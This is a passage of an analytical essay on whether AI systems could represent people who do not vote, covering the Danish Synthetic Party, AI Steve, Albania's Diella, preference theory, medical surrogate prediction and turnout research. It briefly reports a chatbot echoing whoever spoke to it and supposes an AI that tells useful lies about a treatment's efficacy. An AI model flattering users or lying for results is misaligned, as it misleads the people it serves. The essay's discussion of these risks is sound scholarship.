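There is also evidence that people can benefit from unelected spokespeople. In *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy*, de Wilde, Vik and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 people in several countries. They found that activists can make people feel represented by saying things they agree with, and that what activists say matters more than who they are. In the team's preregistered experiment in Sweden, Germany, Italy and Romania, encountering activists who shared their views could raise people's satisfaction with democracy, particularly if they had voted for parties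 that ended up outside the government.

If the message matters more than the messenger, an AI might produce the same effect. But the activists in these studies were human, and the people who gained most had voted and lost, which makes them more like a persistent minority than like abstainers. The studies also measured feelings, and a system that told users what they wanted to hear could make them all feel represented without helping any of them.

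### The Synthetic Party

Denmark's Synthetic Party is a useful test of these ideas because its founders said openly whom they meant to represent. Computer Lars set it up with a non-profit organisation, the MindFuture Foundation, and its figurehead is Leader Lars, a chatbot on the messaging platform Discord. In Saward's terms, the claim looks like this:

- Maker: Computer Lars and its partners.
- Subject: Leader Lars, along with the human candidates who would have sat in parliament as what the founder, Asker Bryld Staunæs, called a "medium" for the AI.
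- Object: non-voters, depicted as people with political visions that no established party offers.
- Referent: the actual Danes who do not vote in parliamentary elections, whom the party put at 15 to 20 percent of citizens.
- Audience: officially, the Danish electorate. In practice it was largely journalists and Discord users from other countries, who had no vote in Denmark.

The foreign press was the most receptive part of this audience. In February 2024 The Guardian illustrated an article about deepfakes and elections with a picture of Joe Biden overlaid with part of the party's Discord chat, in Danish. When asked for its wishes in the chat, the party's bot answered that it only wanted people to take it seriously.

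The claim is weakest in the link between its object, the portrait of non-voters, and its referent, the non-voters themselves. The founders drew that portrait from the publications of more than 200 tiny parties, ranging from the far-right Hard Line to the Vodka Party. Staunæs told Vice that these parties were trying to win seats, which non-voters were not. To infer non-voters' views from these publications, the founders needed evidence that non-voters and the tiny parties want similar things, but they had only their belief that no established party appeals to non-voters.

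Even if that belief were true, non-voters might not like what the fringe parties offer. Hard Line was on the ballot in 2019 and won 1.8 percent of the vote. Everyone who stayed home could have voted for it. A survey could have tested this by showing non-voters the programmes of the Synthetic Party and several established parties, without the names, and asking which they preferred. If they chose the Synthetic Party's no more often than the others, the founders would have learned nothing special about non-voters from the fringe texts.

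Computer Lars's use of the texts raises further doubts. When developers train a language model on a collection of documents, a party that wrote a hundred pages normally has more influence than one that wrote a single page, regardless of how many people agree with each. The founders also planned to use conversations with Leader Lars for further training, so a visitor from abroad who chatted at length could shape a programme meant for silent Danes. Staunæs and a co-author later noted that the chatbot tended to echo the views of whoever was talking to it. The programme could also contradict itself, which Staunæs thought might "expand our imagination about what is possible". That is a reasonable aim for an artwork, but a delegate can't decide how to vote from contradictory instructions.

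Danes showed little interest in the party. The number of signed voter declarations rose from four to 11 during 2022 and stood at 10 when Staunæs co-wrote an academic essay about the party in 2024. Its Discord server then had 29 active members. The essay suggested that such low numbers suit a party that represents people who do not take part in elections. People who don't vote may indeed not sign declarations either. But if low support and a surge of support would both confirm that the party represents them, then support cannot be evidence for that claim. The party would have to show in some other way that it spoke for non-voters.

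Montanaro distinguishes the people affected from those who sustain a representative. In the Danish party's case, the people affected were several hundred thousand non-voters, while artists, journalists and a few dozen Discord users sustained the party. Polish artists had avoided this mismatch in 2001 with Wiktoria Cukt, a virtual candidate for president. She promised to represent internet users who entered their demands and to be as vulgar or as left-wing as they were. Those users had at least asked someone to speak for them, though they did not include anyone who never visited the website.

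By Denmark's next general election, on 24 March 2026 (BTA, *Denmark Election*, 2026), elected politicians were also using AI. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen revealed in 2023 that ChatGPT had written part of a speech she was giving to parliament. In December 2026, Politiken's *Politiker om ai* (2026) described AI as a working tool for members of parliament, one of whom compared it to having a speechwriter, a secretary or an adviser. The newspaper asked how much help politicians should accept before AI is speaking on their behalf. These politicians have a mandate, and voters can remove them for what they say, even if AI drafted it. But people who did not vote benefit from the tool only if a politician decides to use it for them.

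### AI Steve and Diella

AI Steve was an attempt to get authority from voters. The businessman Steve Endacott stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024, with an AI avatar that talked to residents and collected their policy ideas. Local volunteers were to rate the ideas, and Endacott promised to follow the results in Parliament. On paper, this made him a delegate. He won 179 votes and came last. As with Gaitana IA in Colombia, voters had a clear opportunity to refuse. Had Endacott won, he would have spoken for the whole constituency but taken instructions from residents willing to chat with an avatar or rate policies, and people who don't vote may be rare among them.

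Diella, which began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's website, got its position from a politician who already had power. In September of that year Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would take charge of public procurement and keep corruption out of it. In Saward's terms, Rama was the maker, Diella was the subject, and the object was a public tired of bribery. Rama did not claim that Diella knew what any particular group of Albanians wanted. The case for it was that software cannot be bribed, though someone might still be able to bribe or pressure the people who run it. The decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up Diella and for how it worked. Albanians who object to a contract it awards can therefore hold Rama to account at an election, but only with a vote that also covers everything else his government has done.

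## Following what people say they want, what they would want if informed, or what is good for them

Once a builder has decided what gives an AI the right to represent people, they must still decide whether it should follow what those people say they want, what they would want if better informed, or what is good for them. These are often the same for well-informed people who have had decent opportunities. They are more likely to differ for people whom institutions have long ignored, who may have learned to ask for little and may have had few reasons to follow politics.

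### What people say they want

A system that follows stated preferences needs only its constituents' own answers, from a survey or a conversation, and they can easily tell when it gets their preferences wrong. Many AI systems instead learn from what people do, which economists call revealed preferences. But Gabriel points out that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and this is also true of staying home on election day.

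The usual mathematical model of choice doesn't remove this ambiguity. It assumes that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to e^(β·U(c)), where U(c) is the value the person expects from c, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that behaviour alone can't rule out that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. In the model, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. A builder therefore has to assume something about how sensibly people act before inferring any preference from their behaviour.

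Asking people directly avoids this problem, but their answers may express adaptive preferences, wants that have shrunk to fit what they believe they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. For Elster, the change happens without the person intending it, unlike a monk's deliberate effort to want less.

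The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, Sen wrote that a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others". One of Sen's examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, but only 2.5 percent of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half the widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. An AI representative that followed what she said she wanted would argue for keeping her wages the same.

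Serene Khader replied in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that deprived people's choices are often sensible. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may be protecting her relationship with the only person who can support her. Her choice reflects how bad her options are, and she might immediately take a better one if she had it. Khader accepts that some preferences are harmful adaptations that people would probably give up in better conditions. But she argues that outsiders should identify these by talking with the people concerned, not from a distance.

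A survey could help by asking each person which of the available options they would choose, and then what they would choose if everything on a longer list were equally easy to get. If Jayamma asked for equal pay only in answer to the second question, her silence at the kiln was probably a tactic. If she gave the same modest answer to both, the survey would not show whether her wants had adapted or she was simply content.

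Stated wants are hardest to rely on when people have been left out for a long time. Someone whose family has had no say for generations has had much longer to adapt their wants to what they can get than someone who lost one election and still knows what they wanted from it. They are also the least able to object if an AI's builder wrongly decides that their stated wants don't count.

### What they would want if they knew more

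A builder could estimate people's informed preferences instead of accepting what they say they want. Some theorists define a person's interests as these informed preferences. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". That information includes what they would learn by living with the results.

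Nobody has perfect information, so researchers estimate these preferences from people who know more than others. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this in *Uninformed votes* (1996), using surveys taken after six US presidential elections. The method has four steps:

1. Record how each respondent voted, their social characteristics, such as age and income, and how much they know about politics, on a scale from 0 to 1.
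2. Fit a model that lets the effect of each characteristic depend on knowledge. The probability of voting for a given candidate is Φ(Σ xₖ[βₖI + γₖ(1 − I)]), where the xₖ are the person's characteristics and I is their knowledge. The βs describe fully informed people and the γs describe uninformed ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability.
3. Keep each person's characteristics as they are, set I to 1, and calculate the probability again.
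4. Average the new probabilities and compare the result with the actual vote.

If 70 percent of the best-informed low-income renters support a candidate, compared with 50 percent of the least informed, the method gives an uninformed low-income renter a 70 percent chance of supporting that candidate.

Bartels found that voters' actual probabilities of choosing a given candidate differed from their "fully informed" ones by about ten percentage points on average. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, he put actual choices about halfway between informed voting and flipping a coin. Many of the errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Althaus used a similar method on policy questions from the 1988 and 1992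 election surveys and found that ignorance made the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if informed.

These estimated shifts may be too large. They come from comparing different people at one time, and later estimates that corrected for the resulting bias often shrank the effect of information to between a quarter and a half of its original size. If the same correction applied to Bartels's result for incumbents, their advantage would fall from almost five points to between one and two and a half. Political knowledge scores may also partly measure cognitive ability, which giving people information would not change. Simulations that include turnout suggest that more knowledge would mostly raise turnout and strengthen people's existing leanings.

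A deeper objection is that the method replaces people with better-informed people who resemble them. It has no data on how an uninformed renter's views change as she learns. Well-informed renters may differ from her in ways the survey missed, such as belonging to a tenants' union or having grown up in a political family, and the model's estimate of her views would then include opinions that come from those differences. The problem is probably worse for abstainers. If few of them score highly on political knowledge, the model has to rely on well-informed voters, and a system meant to represent nonvoters would repeat voters' views.

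Even an accurate estimate of what people would want if informed might have no authority. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have suggested that policy on some scientific questions should match what an informed public would have decided. Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, replies that this hypothetical decision is at most evidence about which policy is right. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, would give it a much larger role. Everyone would still vote, but a statistical model would convert the votes into those that an informed public would have cast. Keren and Ahlstrom-Vij disagree about whether people must make a decision themselves for it to bind them. A surgeon has to ask a conscious patient for consent even when sure that the patient would agree, which suggests that Keren is right about people who can answer.

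### What is good for them

A builder could also have the system pursue its constituents' interests rather than their wants. The system would then need a theory of what makes a life go well and data on how its constituents are doing. Gabriel lists goods that most accounts of well-being include, such as health, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships, and argues that people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. This approach could have helped Jayamma, because her low pay would count as a harm whether or not she complained.

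But a list of goods doesn't rank them. Moving a family from a damp flat to a dry one across the city may improve the children's health but cut them off from their grandmother. Whoever decides how much each good counts decides for the family, and Burke claimed that licence for trustees. A trustee who overrides people's wishes for their own good acts paternalistically. Most people accept paternalism towards infants, but it is much harder to defend towards adults, particularly abstainers, who can't punish a mistake at the next election unless they start voting. Gabriel adds that serving a person's interests doesn't make an action permissible, since stealing might be in someone's interest.

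### What medicine has measured

Doctors face the same choice when a patient can't speak. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines the two main standards in medical ethics. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate, usually a relative, chooses what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what most promotes the patient's well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a question of fact (what the patient would have decided) and a moral claim (that others should act on the answer). Better prediction helps only with the question of fact.

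Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

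High accuracy can mean little when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 96 percent of the time, but 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have done better. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.18.

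Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. An AI representative's high overall score may likewise come mostly from questions on which nearly everyone agrees, even though the system is needed most on questions that divide people.

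Researchers have since used machine learning for the same task. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third also used the person's broader preferences. All three predicted whether people would want resuscitation better than their partners did, but even the most accurate was right only 70.6 percent of the time.

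Critics also object to using group data at all. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that a prediction based on race, age or income threatens a patient's autonomy because it doesn't rest on that patient's own values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose to address this by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own data. They had not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They acknowledge that nobody can fully check such a model's predictions, because an incapacitated patient can't confirm them and one who recovers may have changed. The best available test is to compare the model's predictions with the answers of people who can still speak.

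Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy for medical decisions, and reported 86.7 percent agreement with it. The sample is tiny, and its members had made the effort to teach the agent what they wanted. People who abstain from voting have not expressed their preferences in elections, though some might do so to a machine. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. A predictor that relies on records may therefore have the least information about the people who most need it.

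People's preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even a patient's own earlier answer can therefore be out of date, and a survey from before the last election may be too.

Many relatives don't try to follow the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of white, educated American women, in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view in the interviews was that surrogates,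 rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The builder of an AI representative may also think their own judgment should decide, but a relative at least knows the patient and usually loves them.

### Whether AI should follow preferences at all

AI researchers disagree about whether AI should be aligned with preferences of any kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should instead align each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what its user wants and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. They observe that much preference learning already works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

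They regard informed preferences as a partial solution. Information can correct factual mistakes, but people whose wants have adapted to oppression may not have made any. Jayamma, for example, knew what the men earned. An AI representative would instead need standards for treating constituents like her, such as telling her what workers elsewhere have won and never presenting its own guess as her demand.

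The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues depends on negotiation, but left-out people are usually missing from negotiations too, so someone would have to represent them there. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, for instance by choosing raters from among those a system could harm. Choosing raters this way could work for brick-kiln workers, but not for people who haven't been born yet.

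In a workshop paper, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise a different objection, that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards. They doubt that including more views is always an improvement. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They warn that a system that faithfully reproduced every group's prejudices would offer a choice of biases.

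One proposal is to have AI pursue competence, meaning results that solve the user's problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The reasoning is that people aspire to these things, even if they often reward the opposite. For example, users say they want honest AI but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Systems could still adapt to local values on questions such as how to weigh growth against conservation, where no outside test shows that one side is right.

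They argue that honesty has to be a fixed limit because an AI judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. For instance, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works, since overconfident patients may stick to it better. This limit is sensible for an AI that acts as a trustee. It could argue for higher pay at the kiln where Jayamma works, but it couldn't tell the owner that she had asked for it if she hadn't.

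The most serious objection to their proposal, which they discuss themselves, is that these limits come from a particular Western tradition and nobody voted for them. They reply that the limits can be tested independently, accuracy against reality and competence against results. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because they also say that the user's goal determines which results count, and a silent constituent has given the system no goal. Their limits could stop an AI representative from lying about abstainers, but would seldom help it decide how to vote on their behalf.

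### One tenant, three votes

Suppose a city votes on how to spend its housing fund. It can pay every tenant a 600-euro rebate, build 2,000 public flats over five years, or repair damp flats while their tenants live elsewhere for three months. One tenant is 58, has asthma and a damp bedroom, and hasn't voted for 20 years. She said in a survey that she would take the rebate because the city never finishes anything it starts. A model like Bartels's predicts that she would prefer the new flats if she were well informed, because most well-informed tenants of her age and income prefer them. Her health would benefit most from the repairs.

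An AI representative would therefore vote for the rebate if it followed her stated preference, for the new flats if it followed her informed preference, and for the repairs if it followed her interests as a doctor might see them. Each vote could be a mistake. She may have chosen the rebate because she has given up hope of anything better, but she may also be behind on her rent and need the 600 euros to avoid eviction. The knowledgeable tenants may prefer the new flats because they expect to be living in the city in five years, while she plans to leave. The repairs might help her lungs but separate her for three months from the neighbour who looks after her.

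Better predictions wouldn't settle which vote to cast, because all three estimates could be accurate and still favor different votes. Unlike a patient in a coma, she can answer the telephone, so someone could call her, tell her about the repairs and the new flats, and ask again. If she still wants the rebate, a system that votes in her name should vote for it and leave arguing for the repairs to people who speak for themselves.

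## What can be learned about people who do not vote

The tenant who had not voted for 20 years could at least be reached by telephone. Her city's election records show only that she did not vote. The standard model of the decision to vote gives an official little reason to conclude from those records that she didn't care who won.

### The calculus of voting

William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published the model in 1968. In the form that Usher (2011) gives it in *What Exactly Is A Duty to Vote?*, a person votes if pB + D > C. The terms are:

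- p: the probability that this one vote changes who wins.
- B: the benefit to the person if their preferred side wins.
- D: the value the person places on voting as a duty to the community.
- C: the cost of voting, such as the time it takes or the wages lost.

Suppose a person would be $100,000 better off if one candidate for president won, and has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Their expected gain from voting, pB, is one cent. For a neighbour who would gain only $100, it is a thousandth of a cent. Both amounts are too small to affect the decision to vote, so if the two feel the same duty and face the same queue, either both will vote or both will stay at home. Whether people vote in a large election therefore depends on their sense of duty and how easily they can vote, and hardly at all on how much they personally have at stake.

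One in ten million is a realistic chance of a single vote deciding a US presidential election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated the chance for each state a week before the 2008 election. They multiplied the probability that a state would be necessary for an Electoral College win by the probability that its vote would be tied if it were. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where it was highest, which included New Mexico and New Hampshire, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put it as high as 1 in a million in the closest contests and at practically zero in Wyoming and Oklahoma. Even at 1 in a million, the $100,000 stake would have an expected value of ten cents.

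A vote is more likely to be decisive in a smaller election. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), Gelman discusses a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that gives a lower bound on this chance. If the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak, the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least about 2q/n, where n is the number of voters and q is the underdog's chance of winning. In a city with 50,000 voters and an underdog with a 25 percent chance, the lower bound is 1 in 100,000, which gives the $100,000 stake an expected value of one dollar. In a lopsided state such as California, q is tiny, so the lower bound is too.

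The benefit of a preferred candidate winning is much larger for a voter who cares about other people. If a voter believes that one candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $3,000. Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan have argued that voting can be rational for such a voter when the stakes are high and the race is close. Abstaining is therefore easy to reconcile with a strong personal interest in the result, but harder to reconcile with a firm belief that one side would be much better for the whole country. Even this inference holds only for people who make the calculation, and Gelman doubts that such calculations are why people vote.

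The D term, which represents a sense of duty to vote, causes a different problem. A 2006 retrospective on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* describes the concern that adding D made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. If D can take whatever value fits a person's choice, no behaviour can contradict the theory. Inferring why someone abstained presents the reverse problem, because a weak sense of duty, a long queue and a small stake in the outcome all look the same in the register.

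Whether abstention distorts the result depends on who abstains. In one of Usher's examples, 100,000 people are eligible to vote, each has a 1 in 6,000 chance of deciding the election, and voting costs each person $10. With no sense of duty, only people with at least $60,000 at stake will vote. If half the electorate stays home, the absentees save $500,000 in total. If they are evenly split between the parties, the same party wins by the same number of votes, whether or not an AI representative votes on their behalf.

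But suppose that 60,000 poorer residents would each gain $40,000 if the left won, and 40,000 richer ones would each gain $100,000 if the right won. With the same cost and the same chance of deciding the result, only the richer residents vote, and the less popular party wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey noted that low turnout among people with little at stake can have the same effect as weighting votes by stake. Usher's argument shows a weakness in this, because stakes in money tend to rise with income, and $40,000 may matter more to a poor family than $100,000 does to a rich one.

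### Why people stay at home

Some non-voters wanted to vote but could not. Stetkiewicz and Searles report that 17 percent of young Americans who did not vote in 2024 gave as their main reason that they were too busy, had other commitments or faced problems such as a lack of childcare. According to USAFacts' *Why don't people vote?*, nearly 10 percent of non-voters who had lived at their address for less than a year blamed registration problems. These people probably have ordinary political preferences that a representative could pass on. Removing the barriers would be better, since they could then cast their own votes.

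The USAFacts figures cover only registered people, which leaves out most non-voters. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 73.6 percent of adult citizens were registered and 65.3 percent voted. So roughly three in four non-voters were not registered, and in states that require advance registration they could not have voted on the day. The totals do not separate those who tried to register and failed from those who never wanted to.

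Other abstainers could easily have voted, but the candidates gave them too little reason to. Political scientists call this indifference when the candidates seem too alike and alienation when even the better one seems too bad. In the model from *The Political Consequences of Alienation-Based and Indifference-Based Voter Abstention* (Adams, Dow and Merrill, 2006), a person votes only if the gap between the candidates exceeds the person's indifference threshold and the preferred candidate's value exceeds the alienation threshold.

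Suppose people count as indifferent if their ratings of two candidates, on a scale from 0 to 100, differ by less than 5, and as alienated if they rate both below 30. Someone who rates the candidates 72 and 70 is indifferent and stays at home, fairly content with either. Someone who rates them 20 and 5 also stays at home, but has a clear preference and dislikes both. If an AI representative votes on behalf of the indifferent person, it adds little more than noise. If it votes for the candidate the alienated person dislikes less, it records support for someone that person rejected, when it could have argued for something neither candidate was offering.

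Adams and colleagues fitted their model to surveys of the 1980, 1984 and 1988 presidential elections, which had checked respondents' turnout against official records. For 1988, they estimated that 19 percent of respondents were alienated but not indifferent, 14 percent were indifferent but not alienated, and 18 percent were both. The figures for the other two years were broadly similar. These estimates probably overstate how much abstention is due to the candidates, because the model assigns every nonvoter to one of these groups. It accounts for other reasons for not voting, such as a car breaking down, only through general traits such as education and past voting, which shift the thresholds for alienation and indifference.

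The balance between indifference and alienation also varies between elections. Katz (2009), in *Policy-Based Abstention in Brazil's 2002 Presidential Election*, used the same kind of model and found that indifference mattered slightly more than alienation. Alienation depended on how informed and how politically effective people felt, while indifference depended on how hard the parties had worked to mobilise them. Weisberg and Grofman, in *Candidate Evaluations and Turnout*, describe two analyses of the 1968 American election. One found that indifference had the greater effect, and the other found indifference mainly among Republicans and alienation among Democrats.

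Bolder positions might not bring abstainers back. Adams and colleagues simulated both 1988 candidates moving one point further from the centre on a seven-point scale. The indifferent share of the electorate fell from about 32 to 29 percent, but the alienated share rose from 37 to 44 percent because most people held moderate views. This is discouraging for a project like the Synthetic Party, which looked for non-voters' wishes at the political fringe.

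A lack of information can look like indifference. In the same survey of young non-voters, 14 percent said they did not know enough about the candidates or about how to vote. A person who can't tell two candidates apart may still have a great deal at stake in the choice. Some uninformed people abstain on purpose, to leave the decision to neighbours who know more and want the same things. A representative that guessed how to vote on their behalf would undo their sensible decision to abstain. It would do better to give them the information and then ask what they want.

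Some people abstain in protest because they think the election is unfair or want to deny the winner a mandate. An AI representative that voted in their name would break their boycott. The most it could properly do is publish their refusal and the reasons they have given for it. Surveys have trouble identifying these people. Of the young non-voters, 24 percent said they did not like the candidates, but someone who was simply indifferent could give that answer as easily as a protester.

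Another 20 percent said voting was not important to them, which sounds like apathy. In *Beyond Apathy*, Kamatayeva and Bartolome Peral (2026) argue that turnout among young Europeans is low more because institutions don't include people their age or take up their concerns than because young people lack interest. They point out that the gap in turnout between young and old has narrowed in several countries but remains wide in Ireland, Latvia and France. If being young made people apathetic, the gap should be more similar across countries. However, countries differ in many other ways, so the variation doesn't prove that institutions are responsible.

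Some non-voters would not want a representative. In a December 2024 Pew survey reported by Governing, a magazine on state and local government, 42 percent of non-voters wished they had voted and 57 percent had no regrets. Of those without regrets, 35 percent said they didn't think their votes would make a difference. Judging by the numbers above, they were right. The people who wished they had voted are the more natural constituency for an AI representative, and a builder could find them by asking non-voters whether they wish they had voted.

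### What non-voters tell pollsters

Asking people whether they voted is unreliable because some non-voters say they did. Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, checked the answers of Pew Research Center's survey panel against three commercial files compiled from state turnout records. They classed people as non-voters if they admitted not voting or if the files showed no record of their vote. They then asked self-declared non-voters which candidate they would have chosen. Non-voters preferred Biden to Trump by 46 percent to 35 in 2020, but Trump to Harris by 44 percent to 40 in 2024.

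The 2024 figures come from 1,842 non-voters, and each percentage has a margin of error of 2.8 points. The margin for the gap between two percentages is larger, about five points here, so on this survey alone non-voters could have been evenly split. But the Cooperative Election Study, a separate academic survey, also found them favouring Trump, by 44 to 40, according to Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025). The two surveys differ more on 2020, when Biden led among non-voters by five points in the Cooperative Election Study and by eleven in Pew's survey.

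Among the same non-voters, those with a preference favoured Democrats over Republicans for the House and Senate by 50 percent to 48, while Democrats lost the actual House vote by about three points. A system that inferred these people's preferences for Congress from their choice of president would have picked the wrong party.

Non-voters' preferences also change quickly. In the Cooperative Election Study, non-voters favoured Obama by 20 points in 2012 and Trump by four in 2024, a swing of 24 points, compared with between five and six points among actual voters. Part of this reflects a change in who stays at home, but a system trained on everything known about non-voters up to 2012 would have confidently represented them as Democrats. Their views shifted again after the 2024 election. By August 2025, Trump's approval among people who had not voted in 2024 had dropped 13 points since he took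 office.

Non-voters in 2024 tended to be younger than voters and to have less formal education. Pew Research Center's *Voter turnout, 2020-2024* reports that 30 percent of non-voters were under 30, compared with 15 percent of voters, and that 48 percent had no education beyond high school, compared with 28 percent of voters. Among citizens old enough to vote in the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, 41 percent voted in all three, 26 percent voted in none, and the remaining third voted in one or two. Millions of people therefore join or leave the group called "non-voters" at every election.

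Pew also found that 48 percent of non-voters identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, but only 40 percent would have voted for Harris. Forty-five percent identified with or leaned towards the Republicans, and 44 percent would have voted for Trump. So at least some Democratic-leaning non-voters did not want their party's candidate, which fits alienation. A representative that voted by party label would still have voted for Harris on their behalf.

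Many non-voters who answer surveys have no opinion on the question asked. The Partnership for Public Service's *Nonvoters are less trusting of the federal government than voters* asked Americans whether they supported the Trump administration's changes to the federal government, and 32 percent of non-voters said they did not know, compared with 4 percent of voters. Pollsters often leave such people out and report percentages of the rest, which assumes that the undecided would split the same way if pressed. But "I don't know" may be a constituent's real position, and an AI representative should count it as one.

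The political scientist Arend Lijphart went further and doubted the opinions that non-voters give. In 1997, he argued that non-voters have mostly given the questions little thought and that no party has tried to mobilise them. If they did vote, he expected their votes to be "quite different from their responses in opinion polls". Researchers can't test this with a poll, but they can by studying how people vote when the law forces them to.

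### What happens when everyone has to vote

Lijphart argued more broadly that voluntary voting is biased by class. Poorer and less educated people vote less, so politicians have less reason to serve them. He therefore recommended compulsory voting. If he was right, election results should move to the left when a government makes voting compulsory.

*Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) studies the effects of compulsory voting in Australia, where wealthy citizens had voted far more than working-class ones. The states adopted compulsory voting at different times, so Fowler could compare changes in states that adopted it with changes over the same years in states that had not. Turnout rose by 24 percentage points, and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats rose by 7 to 10 points. If turnout ended at around 90 percent, the new voters must have been about 26 to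 38 points more likely to support Labor than the existing voters.

In *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2015) tested the effect of compulsory voting on support for policies instead of parties, using federal referendums in the Swiss canton of Vaud between 1908 and 1948. From 1925, apart from a break during the Second World War, Vaud fined anyone who failed to vote two francs, a little more than an unskilled worker's hourly wage, and police went to people's homes to collect it. They compared districts in Vaud with districts in cantons where voting was always voluntary, using referendums on which the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats gave opposite advice.

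Turnout rose by 33 points. As a share of eligible voters, votes for the left's position rose by 23 points and votes for the right's by 10, so about 70 percent of the added votes went to the left. Among valid votes, the left's share rose by 19 points from about 24 percent. The Free Democrats passed the law to give French-speaking cantons more weight in national referendums. The Social Democrats opposed it because they worried that the fine would anger their low-income supporters, so the left is unlikely to have engineered this result.

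The Vaud result is harder to interpret because the left's share rose by 11 points on its core issues, such as pensions and unemployment benefits, but by 37 on other matters, such as foreign policy or transport. Bechtel and colleagues explain that parties had already brought out their supporters for the core issues, so the law had fewer people left to mobilise. Reluctant voters with no view on a transport bill may also have followed the party they felt closest to. In that case, their votes are better evidence of whom they trusted than of what they wanted. All the voters were men, since Swiss women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971.

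Austria is the main counterexample. Its nine states introduced and dropped compulsory voting at different times and rarely enforced the fines. In *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, Hoffman and colleagues analysed elections there from 1949 to 2010. They found that the laws raised turnout by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on who won or how governments spent money. The people who voted because of the laws tended to have no party, little interest in politics and little information about it.

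These results are compatible, because each law brought out different people. Sending police to the door brings out nearly everyone, including poor people with strong reasons to want pensions, while a fine that nobody collects may only bring out people who were nearly willing to vote anyway. Class also divided the parties of the 1920s more sharply than those of later decades. Each study shows what a particular group did in a particular place once the law penalized not voting, rather than what abstainers in general want.

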